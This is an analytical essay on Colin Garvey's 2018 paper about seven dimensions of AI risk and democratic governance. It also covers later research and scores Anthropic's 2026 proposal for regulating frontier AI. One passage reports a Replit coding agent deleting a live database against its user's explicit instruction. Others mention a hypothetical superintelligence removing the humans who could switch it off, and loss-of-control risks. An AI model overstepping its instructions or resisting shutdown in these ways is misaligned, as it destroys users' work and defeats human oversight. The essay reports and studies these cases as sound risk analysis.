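# Colin Garvey's 2018 paper on seven dimensions of AI risk and democratic governance

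## What the paper is and what it argues against

*AI Risk Mitigation Through Democratic Governance* is a two-page paper about the dangers of artificial intelligence and who should have a say in dealing with them. Colin Garvey, then a doctoral candidate at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, presented it in New Orleans in February 2018 at the first Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) ran the conference jointly. Garvey argues that public debate has fixed on whether AI will wipe out humanity, and so neglects seven other kinds of harm, from military to spiritual. He also argues that technical safety work alone cannot deal with those harms, because part of the problem is who decides what AI research to do.

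The paper outlines a dissertation in progress and reports no results. It came out of the AIES 2018 conference's student programme, which accepted 20 of more than 70 applicants, according to Benjamin Kuipers and Nicholas Mattei in the newsletter *AI Matters* (2018). Each accepted student presented a poster and could publish a thesis abstract. Garvey's abstract is on pages 366 and 367 of the proceedings, among the other student posters (dblp, *AIES 2018*, 2018).

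The paper exists in two versions. Garvey submitted the earlier one with his application in December 2017, and the conference website still hosts it as *AI Risk Mitigation through Democratic Governance* (2017). The title in the proceedings adds *Introducing the 7-Dimensional AI Risk Horizon*, but the word "horizon" doesn't appear in the 2017 text. AIES's *Call for Papers* for students set the deadline for final versions a month after the conference so that authors could incorporate comments, so the text may have changed as well as the title. The quotations below are from the 2017 version.

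Garvey taught English in Japan for four years and became a Zen Buddhist monk there before starting his doctorate in 2014, according to *HAI Fellow Colin Garvey* (2020), an interview from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI. He finished his thesis, *Averting a.i. catastrophe* (2019), spent the following year as a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, and later published as Shunryu Colin Garvey. His field, science and technology studies (STS), is the social-scientific study of how people make, use and govern science and technology. STS researchers tend to treat a technology as the outcome of particular people's choices, and to ask who made those choices and who had no part in them. This is why Garvey says he attends to "the who as much as the what" of AI risk.

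The paper's other key term is existential risk, which Garvey uses to mean only human extinction. Philosophers commonly use it to also include any permanent loss of humanity's future, such as a global tyranny that never ends.

Garvey's dissertation is about the risks of AI and what people can do about them. He plans three parts. In the first, he maps the seven dimensions of risk, asking how scientists, developers, entrepreneurs, funders and users create the risks and who is exposed to them. In the second, he examines the safety measures he has come across in his fieldwork and how well they deal with those risks. In the third, he looks at the political structure of decisions about AI research and at ways to change it. His framework for this comes from *A Framework for Evaluating Barriers to the Democratization of Artificial Intelligence*, a companion abstract he presented in New Orleans the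 same week. He plans to end by asking what the case of AI can teach about the framework.

Garvey draws on documents from AI institutions, technology companies and governments, and on interviews with technical experts, social scientists and laypeople. He also did participant observation, which means joining an activity to study the people in it, at AI conferences and laboratories in the United States and Japan. These methods are sensible for finding out how people in the field think about risk and who gets to decide, but much weaker for establishing how large a risk is or what the wider public believes. Garvey does not say how many interviews he did, name any laboratory or quote anyone he spoke to, so the paper's claims rest in practice on the published works he cites.

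### The argument against utopia and dystopia

Garvey opens with a quarrel between celebrities. Elon Musk had tweeted that AI was more dangerous than North Korea's nuclear weapons, while Mark Zuckerberg and others had defended it as "essentially risk-free". Most people, Garvey writes, came away still wondering whether AI was dangerous or not. From there he argues roughly as follows:

1. Utopians see no risk in AI.
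2. Dystopians see only one risk, extinction.
3. So utopians think that nobody needs to do anything, and dystopians think that nobody can.
4. A debate between these two camps leaves little room to steer AI towards good results for most people.

Garvey adds that the field of AI paid little attention to risk until 2014, when the physicist Stephen Hawking began to warn in the press of human extinction. Others took up the warning, and the debate stayed focused on extinction.

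Zuckerberg is the only utopian Garvey names, and he cites no text in which anyone claims that AI carries no risk. The field also has more than two camps. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) used STS methods to examine manifesto-style texts about AI and found three groups: people who fear extinction, people who want to speed AI up, and critical scholars concerned with present harms that stem from inequality. Garvey clearly belongs with the critical scholars, but he leaves them out of his sketch of the debate, which makes the debate look emptier than it was.

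Garvey cites *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and a collection edited by Vincent Müller as examples of the dystopian view. Bostrom worries mainly about extinction and comparable disasters, but it is hard to read his book, subtitled *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, as a claim that nothing can be done. He discusses ways to confine a powerful system, limit its abilities, install tripwires that shut it down when it behaves suspiciously, and give it goals that humans could endorse. He argues for speeding up protective research relative to dangerous research, and for a principle that superintelligence should serve all of humanity. He also discusses what would happen to wages once machines could do most human work. He doubts that several of these remedies would hold, but he doesn't conclude that there are none. Garvey almost certainly knew this, since his *Curriculum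 Vitae* (2022) lists a review of the book from 2016.

Hawking's warning doesn't fit the description any better. In its best-known version, *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Hawking, Russell and two other scientists (2014) complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem, and urged readers to ask what they could do now to improve the odds. Moss (2014), in a notice at Cambridge, described the piece as a call for more research. The four scientists also mentioned autonomous weapons as a near-term concern and economic upheaval as a medium-term one, both of which are on Garvey's own list.

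Extinction and everyday harm are also difficult to treat as separate subjects. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes how disinformation, the concentration of wealth and power, and similar harms could make one another worse until together they amount to a catastrophe. Anyone who fears this outcome has reason to study the harms Garvey wants studied.

Garvey gave a better version of the argument two years later, in an interview with Stanford HAI. He said both stories feed technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course whatever people want. Someone who accepts this can only ask how to adapt, which suits the people who profit from AI. On this reading, what Bostrom or Hawking believed matters much less than what their audience took away, and a reader may well remember the killer robot and forget the chapters of remedies. A defender of Garvey could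 add that Bostrom's remedies are mostly work for specialists and leave ordinary citizens with little to do. This version seems to me to avoid the earlier objections, but it turns the argument into an empirical claim about audiences, for which Garvey offered no evidence.

The historical claim is also weakly supported. Garvey writes that the warnings of 2014 "locked the emerging conversation into a trajectory that stifled more nuanced views", and supports this with a magazine article about Musk. He doesn't count news stories or speakers. Nine of the thirteen works in his reference list deal with jobs, bias, manipulation or military rivalry, and seven of those nine came out after 2014, which is evidence against his claim. The conference he was addressing also already covered much of what he recommended. According to Kuipers and Mattei, it opened with a panel on superhuman intelligence, then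 gave whole sessions to bias and fairness, legal responsibility and governance.

The conversation began before 2014. In the Stanford interview, Garvey described wide discussion of automation in the 1950s and 1960s, and panels on the social impact of AI at the ACM's 1984 meeting. He said people forgot these debates each time enthusiasm for AI collapsed. This history is hard to reconcile with the 2018 paper, though it might also support part of it, because Hawking's warning would have had less competition if people had forgotten earlier discussions of work and society.

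### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

Garvey's complaint later became common. Some specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) thought that stories about superintelligence might distract from pressing problems. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* asked people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) responds to that editorial.

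The most direct test comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three preregistered survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each participant was randomly assigned to read nothing or five headlines with short lead texts about either existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

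Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines in points on the rating scale. The last column shows the P value, adjusted for the large number of tests. By convention, a value below 0.05 is statistically significant.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
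|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
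| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the figures for immediate risks is negative, though they should all be negative if talk of extinction pushed other worries aside. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less, but the result fell just short of significance and did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in the third study also rated immediate risks well above existential ones for capability and likelihood, and about the same for impact, whichever headlines they had read.

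This is good evidence against the simplest form of the complaint, that a reader who takes in a warning about extinction stops caring about bias or jobs. It also counts against the idea that the public sees AI only as heaven or hell. But Garvey's claim was about a conversation that developed over years, and showing people five headlines in one sitting cannot reveal what editors publish, what foundations fund or what legislators work on. Talk of extinction could take space, money and time from other risks without changing individual opinions. Gilardi concludes in a University of Zurich release that public debate should not be "either-or", and Garvey would presumably agree.

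Garvey also hoped that a finer breakdown of risks would draw more people into the discussion, and this hope is better supported by the evidence. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and report that concern about AI rises when a message deals with jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to produce lasting mobilisation. The team works largely in advocacy, and people who express concern in a survey may not turn up to a meeting, but the result fits what Garvey expected.

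Many people in AI blamed public fear of the technology on hostile journalism illustrated with pictures from the *Terminator* films. Garvey called this belief the "Terminator Syndrome" and suggested in a 2019 editorial that it was a barrier to public engagement. Garvey and Maskal (2020) then tested the claim about the press in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*. They used Google's software to score the emotional tone of news coverage from 1956 to 2018 and found no support for the claim that it was negative. Later work is more mixed. *The guarded engagement loop* (2026) cites a global study in which most AI headlines were neutral but more were negative than positive, and the researchers featured in Rutgers' *Samuel and Colleagues Examine the Rise of AI Phobia* want to counter what they regard as fear-driven coverage.

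To Garvey, the 2020 finding meant that developers could no longer dismiss public worry as the work of scaremongering reporters. It gives less support to his earlier claim that alarm about extinction had captured the debate, which would lead one to expect a darker tone after 2014. But tone is a poor guide to subject matter, since an article about superintelligence can be cheerful and one about layoffs gloomy. Settling the point would require counting which risks the newspapers covered.

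## The seven dimensions of AI risk

In his 2018 paper, Garvey lists seven dimensions of AI risk: military, political, economic, social, environmental, psychophysiological and spiritual. He gives the first four a paragraph each and only names the other three. His evidence comes from books, journalism and research published between 2012 and 2017, years before ChatGPT's release, so some of it is dated.

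### The four dimensions Garvey describes

In discussing military risk, Garvey focuses on autonomous weapons rather than "Terminator-like scenarios". These weapons can choose and attack a target without a person approving the strike. He writes that the United States, China and Russia lead in producing them. Supporters expect the weapons to save lives, but Garvey responds, without giving examples, that they are "likely to introduce many new problems".

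Garvey also warns of an arms race, on the grounds that journalists already use the phrase for China's investments in AI. The one article he cites, by Elsa Kania, has a question mark after the phrase in its title. This is evidence that people talk about an arms race, not that one exists, though the talk may help to start one. Garvey came close to saying that talk can have this effect in his 2020 interview with Stanford HAI. He said that big technology companies were persuading officials to spend more on military AI, and that people in security circles were arguing that America had no choice but to defeat China. He expected a long contest of this kind to become "a race to the bottom".

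Governments now take autonomous weapons seriously enough to negotiate about them. In November 2026 countries met to review the UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons, a meeting Euronews previewed in *Countries to decide future of ‘killer robots’ at UN conference* (2026). Halfway through, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for such an agreement and so has an interest in a high count. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to act at once to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. None of this measures how much harm the weapons do, but it shows that Garvey's concern is no longer marginal.

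On political risk, Garvey argues that AI gives elites new tools to manipulate opinion and exploit people who have less. His example is the 2016 American presidential election. He writes that Facebook's news feed and Google's search results kept voters in "echo chambers" where they saw only their own side's views. Right-wing groups used AI to spread false news and messages that stirred up suspicion of ethnic and religious groups. Campaigns also used "micro-targeting", which means using personal data to find the people a message is most likely to sway and showing it to them.

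Garvey cites only Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* in this paragraph. It came out two months before the vote, so he has no source for what happened in the election. He also moves quickly from what the tools can do to claims about what they did. A campaign can buy a targeted advert without changing anyone's mind, and he doesn't estimate how many votes the tools changed.

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The models changed people's opinions, but tailoring arguments to the individual added little. Models were much more persuasive when developers had trained them to persuade or instructed them to fill their answers with facts and evidence, though these methods also tended to make them less accurate. The results support Garvey's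 concern about persuasion by AI, but micro-targeting may not be the most worrying part of it. The effects may also be smaller outside a study, because people scrolling past an advert pay less attention than study participants.

On economic risk, Garvey cites two estimates of the share of workers in jobs at risk of automation. Frey and Osborne estimated in 2013 that it was 47% in the United States, while Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn estimated in 2016 that it was 9% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Garvey takes the gap as a sign of how uncertain experts are.

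Much of the gap comes from method. Frey and Osborne asked machine-learning researchers which of 70 occupations a computer could take over, then used an algorithm to extend the answers to 702 occupations. Arntz and her colleagues looked at the tasks individual workers reported doing. A bookkeeper who spends half the week talking to clients counts as replaceable under the first method, because bookkeeping as an occupation does, but probably not under the second. Both teams estimated what machines could do, not how many people would lose their jobs.

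By 2025 economists could look at employment itself. Brynjolfsson, whose earlier book Garvey cites, worked with Chandar and Chen on records from a large American payroll company for *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They found that since generative AI came into wide use, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The study controlled for shocks to individual firms, but other economists suspect that higher interest rates and a correction after heavy pandemic hiring explain part of the fall. If the result holds, it fits Garvey's approach fairly well, because the distribution of the losses is more striking than their modest total.

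Garvey argues that AI poses a social risk because it learns from data that people produce, and so reproduces their prejudices. In the main study he cites, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan examined word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each word by the words that tend to appear near it. In embeddings built from text on the web, names common among white Americans were closer to pleasant words than names common among Black Americans were. Garvey then points to criminal sentencing, where the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, the program wrongly rated Black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people.

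The sentencing case is more complicated than Garvey has room to explain. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Researchers then proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score cannot in general be fair in both senses. Somebody has to choose which kind of fairness the courts will apply, and the question of who makes that choice would have supported Garvey's larger argument better than the question about data.

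In medicine, the evidence of unequal performance is now fairly solid. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity*, a survey of research since the pandemic, found a well-established literature on tools that work less well for some groups of patients, and persistent weakness in checking for the problem. It also concluded that the effect on equality depends less on whether AI is used than on conditions such as internet access, language support and oversight. A second review, *Bias in Medical AI in Relation to Patient Empowerment and Digital Equity*, describes tools whose designers assumed that patients read well, speak the main language and are always online. Biased data is therefore one of several causes of the harm, and cleaning the data would not remove the others.

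### The three he only names

Garvey's 2018 paper gives no definition, example or source for environmental, psychophysiological or spiritual risk. Environmental risk is fairly easy to guess at, since *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) lists the energy used to train AI among AI's familiar social risks. "Psychophysiological" normally refers to the connections between mind and body, but a reader can't tell whether Garvey meant addiction, loneliness, poor sleep or something else.

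The best clue to what Garvey means by "spiritual", the most unusual word on the list, is an interview he gave to Stanford HAI two years later. Asked whether his Buddhism had anything to do with his interest in AI, he said that he saw a huge risk of "a profound kind of spiritual suffering". He mentioned deaths of despair (from suicide, drugs and alcohol) in the United States and a steep rise in suicide and depression among teenagers, including middle-class ones. He said that material abundance was not bringing happiness or meaning. In his view, people can often bear serious suffering if they know it means something, but many young people he knew saw a bleak future and weren't sure where the meaning was.

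This makes spiritual risk sound like the danger that people will lose their sense of what life is for. That is a reasonable fear about a technology that may do much of the work people now take pride in. But Garvey was answering a question about his religion, not defining a term from his earlier list. He also did not claim that AI caused the deaths and depression he described, which had other causes, and he said he would love to see AI help. He also mentioned "psychological and personal suffering", so the border between spiritual and psychophysiological risk is still vague.

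### From "spiritual" to "existential"

By the time Garvey finished his thesis in August 2019, he had replaced "spiritual" with "existential" in his list of seven risks. In the abstract he lists military, political, economic, social, environmental, psycho-physiological and existential risk. In the 2020 interview he again included existential risk among his examples and left out spiritual risk, although he talked about spiritual suffering a few minutes later. He doesn't explain the change in the abstract or the interview, and no other explanation is known.

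Whatever the reason, adding extinction to the list in 2019 changed Garvey's argument. In 2018 he offered the seven dimensions to broaden a debate that considered only extinction, but he left extinction off the list. Readers who feared it had to either reject his list or set their fear aside. The 2019 list put extinction seventh, alongside risks such as unemployment and discrimination, so Garvey could say he was widening the debate without excluding anyone. He also now argued that all seven kinds of risk have the same source, the way a small group of experts makes decisions about AI.

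The newer list is more complete and easier to defend, but its categories are less distinct. "Military" and "economic" describe which part of life suffers, whereas "existential" describes how bad things get. A war fought with AI weapons that killed everyone would be both a military risk and an existential one.

### What a "dimension" is

In the companion abstract, Garvey used "dimensions" in something like the mathematical sense, where dimensions are independent. You can't work out a point's longitude from its latitude, for example. Each of the abstract's twenty "dimensions" is a question, and an evaluator scores a technology from one to five on every one.

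Garvey's seven dimensions are areas of life in which AI can do harm, and they have no scores. He calls them "categories" in the 2018 paper and "domains" in the interview, and either word would have been clearer. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses "dimension" more literally. It describes every risk by the same seven properties, such as intent, reach and linearity, much as one might record the height, weight and age of every patient.

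The dimensions overlap, as one of Garvey's examples shows. Suppose a campaign uses AI to find voters who are anxious about immigration and sends them an advert suggesting that a local ethnic minority is dangerous. Garvey classes this as a political risk because it manipulates voters, but it also encourages discrimination, which he calls a social risk. If employers who saw the advert stop hiring people from the minority, the harm is also economic, and the fear those people then live with may well count as psychophysiological.

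I don't think this overlap matters much for Garvey's purpose. In the Stanford HAI interview, he explained that separating the dimensions lets us ask who benefits and who is at risk in each. Politically, the advert benefits a campaign and deceives voters. Socially, it also harms people who may never have seen it, and anyone who classified the advert only as political would miss them. The overlap is a problem only for someone who wants to count incidents or compare the sizes of the dimensions, because the same advert would be counted three or four times.

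An AI agent that acts against its instructions is harder to place in Garvey's list. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by writing and running code. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent made by the company Replit had deleted a live database after he had told it to make no changes. Garvey's list covers the economic damage, but a careless employee could have caused the same loss. The case is worth recording as an AI risk because a machine did what its user had forbidden, and none of the seven items in the 2018 list covers that.

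Garvey could reply that his question about who creates the risk still applies, since a company sold the agent and somebody let it reach live data. That is a good question, and engineers can be too quick to skip it. But it doesn't explain why the agent ignored the instruction, and whoever has to prevent the next case needs to know whether the agent lost track of the order or understood it and went ahead anyway. The 2019 list helps only at the extreme. Permanent loss of control over AI would belong under "existential", but a deleted database doesn't, and the list has no category for small failures of the same kind. By contrast, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* includes both sudden and gradual loss of control among the risks it covers.

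### Whether the other dimensions can add up to an existential one

The "existential" dimension may not be a separate danger from the other six, although listing it beside them suggests that it is. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a reason to doubt the separation by distinguishing two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt. In the standard example, a superintelligent system told to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources and removes the humans who might switch it off. An accumulative catastrophe builds up from smaller harms, which gradually weaken society until some shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, where individually trivial emissions add up to a significant total.

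The accumulative route requires harms that reinforce one another, and Kasirzadeh concentrates on how they might do so in the economy, politics and the military. Automation makes the rich richer, because they can best afford to adapt. Governments watch their citizens more closely, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. Military rivalry pushes AI development in directions that increase the rivalry. Damage in one part of society then spreads to the others, leaving society less able to absorb each new shock.

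She illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040. Automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake material has made public debate almost impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and the world economy has split into rival blocs led by the United States and China. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Governments are too busy with crises and failing infrastructure at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

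Garvey listed most of the elements in 2018 under political, economic, social and military risk. But he treated them separately and never asked what happens when they combine, which might have given him a stronger argument.

The story is a thought experiment, though, and its ending doesn't fit Kasirzadeh's argument well. She says that once society is fragile enough, a modest disturbance could bring it down, but a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster even in a healthy society. The story would support her better if the final disturbance were one that a country today could easily withstand.

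Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or permanently ruining its prospects. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis becomes a global one. This explains how a collapse could spread, but not why nobody would rebuild afterwards. The pandemic is also an awkward example, since most of the economies it disrupted recovered within a few years. Another objection is that so many interacting harms are impossible to track. Kasirzadeh replies that the real world is complicated and that a simpler model would be misleading, and she calls for simulations and for monitoring that could give early warning. She accepts that nobody yet knows where the critical thresholds are.

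The answer also depends on what "existential" means. Kasirzadeh uses the term broadly, to include a permanent collapse with survivors. In the 2018 paper Garvey meant only extinction, and it is much harder to see how unemployment, propaganda and discrimination could kill everyone, unless they led to a war that did. In Kasirzadeh's sense, it seems plausible that the other six dimensions could add up to an existential catastrophe, though no one has shown that this is likely. If they can, "existential" is a separate seventh dimension only for decisive catastrophes, in which a single system does the damage, because accumulative ones would consist of the other six.

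## The case for democratic governance and its twenty questions

Garvey proposes the same remedy for every kind of harm on his list, which is to change who makes decisions about AI research and how they make them. His argument in the 2018 paper is short:

1. The safety strategies he saw in his fieldwork deal with narrow technical questions.
2. Risk also comes from who decides what to build, and from the economic, social and political setting in which they decide.
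3. Purely technical measures leave both of these as they are.
4. So purely technical measures are not enough.

Autonomous weapons are an example of what he means. Engineers can make them more accurate, harder to hack and quicker to obey an order to stop. Those improvements don't settle whether an army should own such weapons or what a rival army will build in response, and generals may use a reliable weapon more often than a faulty one. A program that targets anxious voters with a misleading advert also does harm when it works properly.

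The conclusion is hard to dispute for harms like these, but technical work remains necessary. If a citizens' assembly voted that coding agents must never delete a database without permission, someone would still have to build an agent that obeys. Garvey seems to accept this, since he writes of expanding the range of strategies rather than replacing the existing ones. His first premise is harder to assess because he doesn't name the strategies he observed.

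Even if the present way of making decisions adds to the risk, a more democratic way might add just as much. Voters have often supported arms programmes, and people who enjoy cheap AI services may not want AI development to slow down.

Garvey went further in his 2019 thesis, tracing all seven kinds of risk to "technocratic" decisions by experts. He adds in the abstract that a small elite stands to gain enormously while most people bear the danger. This is a plausible account of one cause of risk, since people who profit from a product and don't suffer when it fails tend to take more chances with it.

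Showing that all seven kinds of risk come from this source is much harder. If experts and executives made nearly all the decisions Garvey studied, he had nothing to compare them with. A proper test would compare the harm done by AI projects in which the public had real authority with the harm done by similar projects in which it had none. The claim also fits poorly with the disobedient coding agent, because the agent would have the same fault no matter who had approved the project.

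### Intelligent trial and error

Garvey's reasons for expecting democratic decisions to be safer come from Edward Woodhouse, his doctoral adviser. In the 1980s Woodhouse and Joseph Morone studied how societies had governed dangerous technologies, including nuclear power and recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources). Garvey told Stanford HAI that by the late 1980s nobody had destroyed the world or released a synthetic plague, although earlier critics had been very pessimistic about controlling such technologies. Woodhouse wanted to know what people had done right. He and Morone published *Averting Catastrophe* in 1986, and the title of Garvey's thesis echoes theirs.

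Woodhouse's answer was a set of five strategies called intelligent trial and error (ITE). Ordinary trial and error means doing something, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, which is a poor method if the first error could kill thousands of people. The strategies are meant to keep errors small, notice them early and leave room to fix them. When a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material, and the industry could learn from the accident. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no comparable building.

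In the student abstract that supplies the 2018 paper's framework, Garvey sets out four questions for each strategy:

| Strategy | Questions |
|---|---|
| Public deliberation | 1. Did it start early in development? 2. Do people debate as many different concerns as is feasible? 3. How well informed are they? 4. Is the debate deep and recurring, or short and superficial? |
| Democratic decision making | 5. Do all significant stakeholders have representatives? 6. How transparent is the process? 7. Do advocates or critics of the technology bear the burden of proof? 8. Do several parties share the authority to decide? |
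| Prudence | 9. Are there strict precautions from the start, such as containment? 10. Are there extra precautions for worst cases and unknown dangers? 11. Do developers scale up gradually or rush to market? 12. How easy is it to recall, update or shut down the technology? |
| Learning from experience | 13. How strict is testing before release? 14. Do groups with different interests monitor the technology, with enough money to do it well? 15. What capacity is there to correct errors? 16. How strong are the incentives to correct them? |
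| Appropriate expertise | 17. What counteracts innovators' conflicts of interest? 18. Does anyone study how the organisations involved could learn better? 19. How much expert advice do "have-not" groups get? 20. How many skilled communicators deal with the wider public? |

Garvey supports the first strategy by arguing that democracies usually debate laws at length before adopting them but don't do the same with new technologies, even though technologies also shape people's lives. The "have-nots" are groups that have a stake in the outcome but little money or power, and they may need their own expert to argue with a company's experts.

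Many of the questions have little to do with democracy in the usual sense. A dictatorship could build containment structures, test its products strictly and introduce them slowly, and it would earn points for this on what Garvey calls a scale of democratization. The history that inspired ITE also supports caution more clearly than public participation, at least in the case of recombinant DNA. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some recombinant DNA experiments, and in 1975 a meeting made up mostly of scientists agreed on safety rules at Asilomar in California. These experts were prudent, but they made the decisions largely among themselves.

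According to Garvey, Woodhouse also started from cases that had gone right. To learn which strategies mattered, one would want to know how often people had followed them and still had a disaster.

### The grade and what it hides

An evaluator grades a technology by scoring it from 1 to 5 on each of the twenty questions and dividing the total by 100. The lowest possible total is 20, so even a technology developed recklessly, in secret and without listening to anyone gets 20%. A technology that scores 3 on every question gets 60%, and so does one with ten 5s and ten 1s, even if the 1s include every question on precaution.

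In a more extreme case, developers might consult everyone, publish everything and test thoroughly, but take no initial precautions, make no plans for the worst, rush to market and sell a product that nobody can recall. With 5s on sixteen questions and 1s on the four about prudence, they would still score 84%, even though good work elsewhere shouldn't make up for such serious failures.

An evaluator could avoid this by grading each strategy separately or by requiring a minimum score for prudence. Garvey suggests neither, and he doesn't explain what separates a 2 from a 3. If one evaluator scores every question one point higher than another does, their grades for the same technology will differ by 20 percentage points.

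Garvey reports four barriers to democratization, based on "preliminary evaluations". People talk about AI as if its path were fixed, which leaves the public only the choice of being for or against it. Military and corporate leaders make decisions behind closed doors and leave out most of the people affected. Research moves so fast that developers have little incentive to take precautions and organisations have no time to respond to the effects. Finally, Garvey doubts that industry groups such as the Partnership on AI can deal with their members' conflicts of interest. The abstract gives no scores for AI.

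These barriers are recognisable, and finding them didn't require a total score, so the questions seem more useful as a checklist than as a grade. Garvey also suggests that changing how decisions are made may do more good than professional codes of ethics or laws restricting particular technologies. He doesn't compare the results of these approaches, and the contrast is odd because passing laws is one of the main ways a democracy makes decisions.

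### Access and control

When Garvey wrote the abstract, Microsoft, Google and IBM had all adopted the "democratization" of AI as a goal. They meant that they were putting code libraries and other developer tools online for free. Garvey couldn't see how this differed from older movements for free software and open access. In the interview with Stanford HAI, he called it economic democratization, which gives people access to a product, and contrasted it with political democratization, which is closer to popular control. If a company trains a model on people's data without their consent, for instance, he sees both an ethical lapse and a decision made without anyone involved to defend the public's privacy.

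Later researchers have drawn finer distinctions. *Democratising AI* (2023) separates the democratization of use, development, profits and governance, and treats governance as the fundamental one, because wider use or development is good only if it serves the people it affects. According to *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024), researchers in machine learning and language processing still mostly use "democratization" in its older sense of access.

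The two senses can conflict. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone with suitable computers can run and modify it, which is about as much access as a company can give. But nobody can then recall the model, so it would do badly on Garvey's question about shutting a technology down, and the public still has no say over what the company trains next.

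### Four questions for Anthropic's proposals

The twenty questions can be applied to a recent plan for regulating AI. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, outlined a law for frontier models, the most capable ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside companies, a limit on AI systems improving their successors, and control over the pace of the whole industry. The scores that follow are illustrative, not Garvey's, and apply to the plan as if it were already law.

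Would development scale up gradually? Amodei suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build later ones. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, wants a much longer slowdown, and its forecasts are very uncertain. But Garvey's test is whether society has time to react, and a few months is not long for a legislature, so the plan gets a 3.

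Outside monitoring is the November plan's best feature, and it gets a 4. Government agencies or licensed organisations would have to test each frontier model, and embedded evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. In September Amodei had compared outside monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. The commentator Dave Karpf objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The plan would partly meet this objection by letting the government block a model's training or release. However, Garvey also wants the monitors to have different interests, and the plan relies mainly on technical specialists.

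The burden of proof is less clear. The government could block a model that presented an "unacceptable risk", according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. This suggests that a company could go ahead unless officials showed that the danger was too great, whereas the maker of a new medicine normally has to show that it is safe before selling it. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that obeying the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits, but that it should be liable only when it has failed to take reasonable care. After an accident, an injured person would generally have to prove that failure. Amodei is also open to blocking models whose abilities have grown without matching improvements in safety, which could shift the burden if the company had to demonstrate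 those improvements. Without that requirement, the plan gets a 2.

Representation is the most contentious question, and a score of 2 seems fair. Congress would pass the law, so American voters would have their usual representatives, and Amodei wants states to be free to go further in most areas. But in Stanton's account, only companies, evaluators and regulators have a continuing role, and groups such as workers or patients have none. Amodei also rejects a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026), published a few days before the plan, argues that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such a technology at all. Amodei offers the public a say in how fast companies build it but assumes they will build it.

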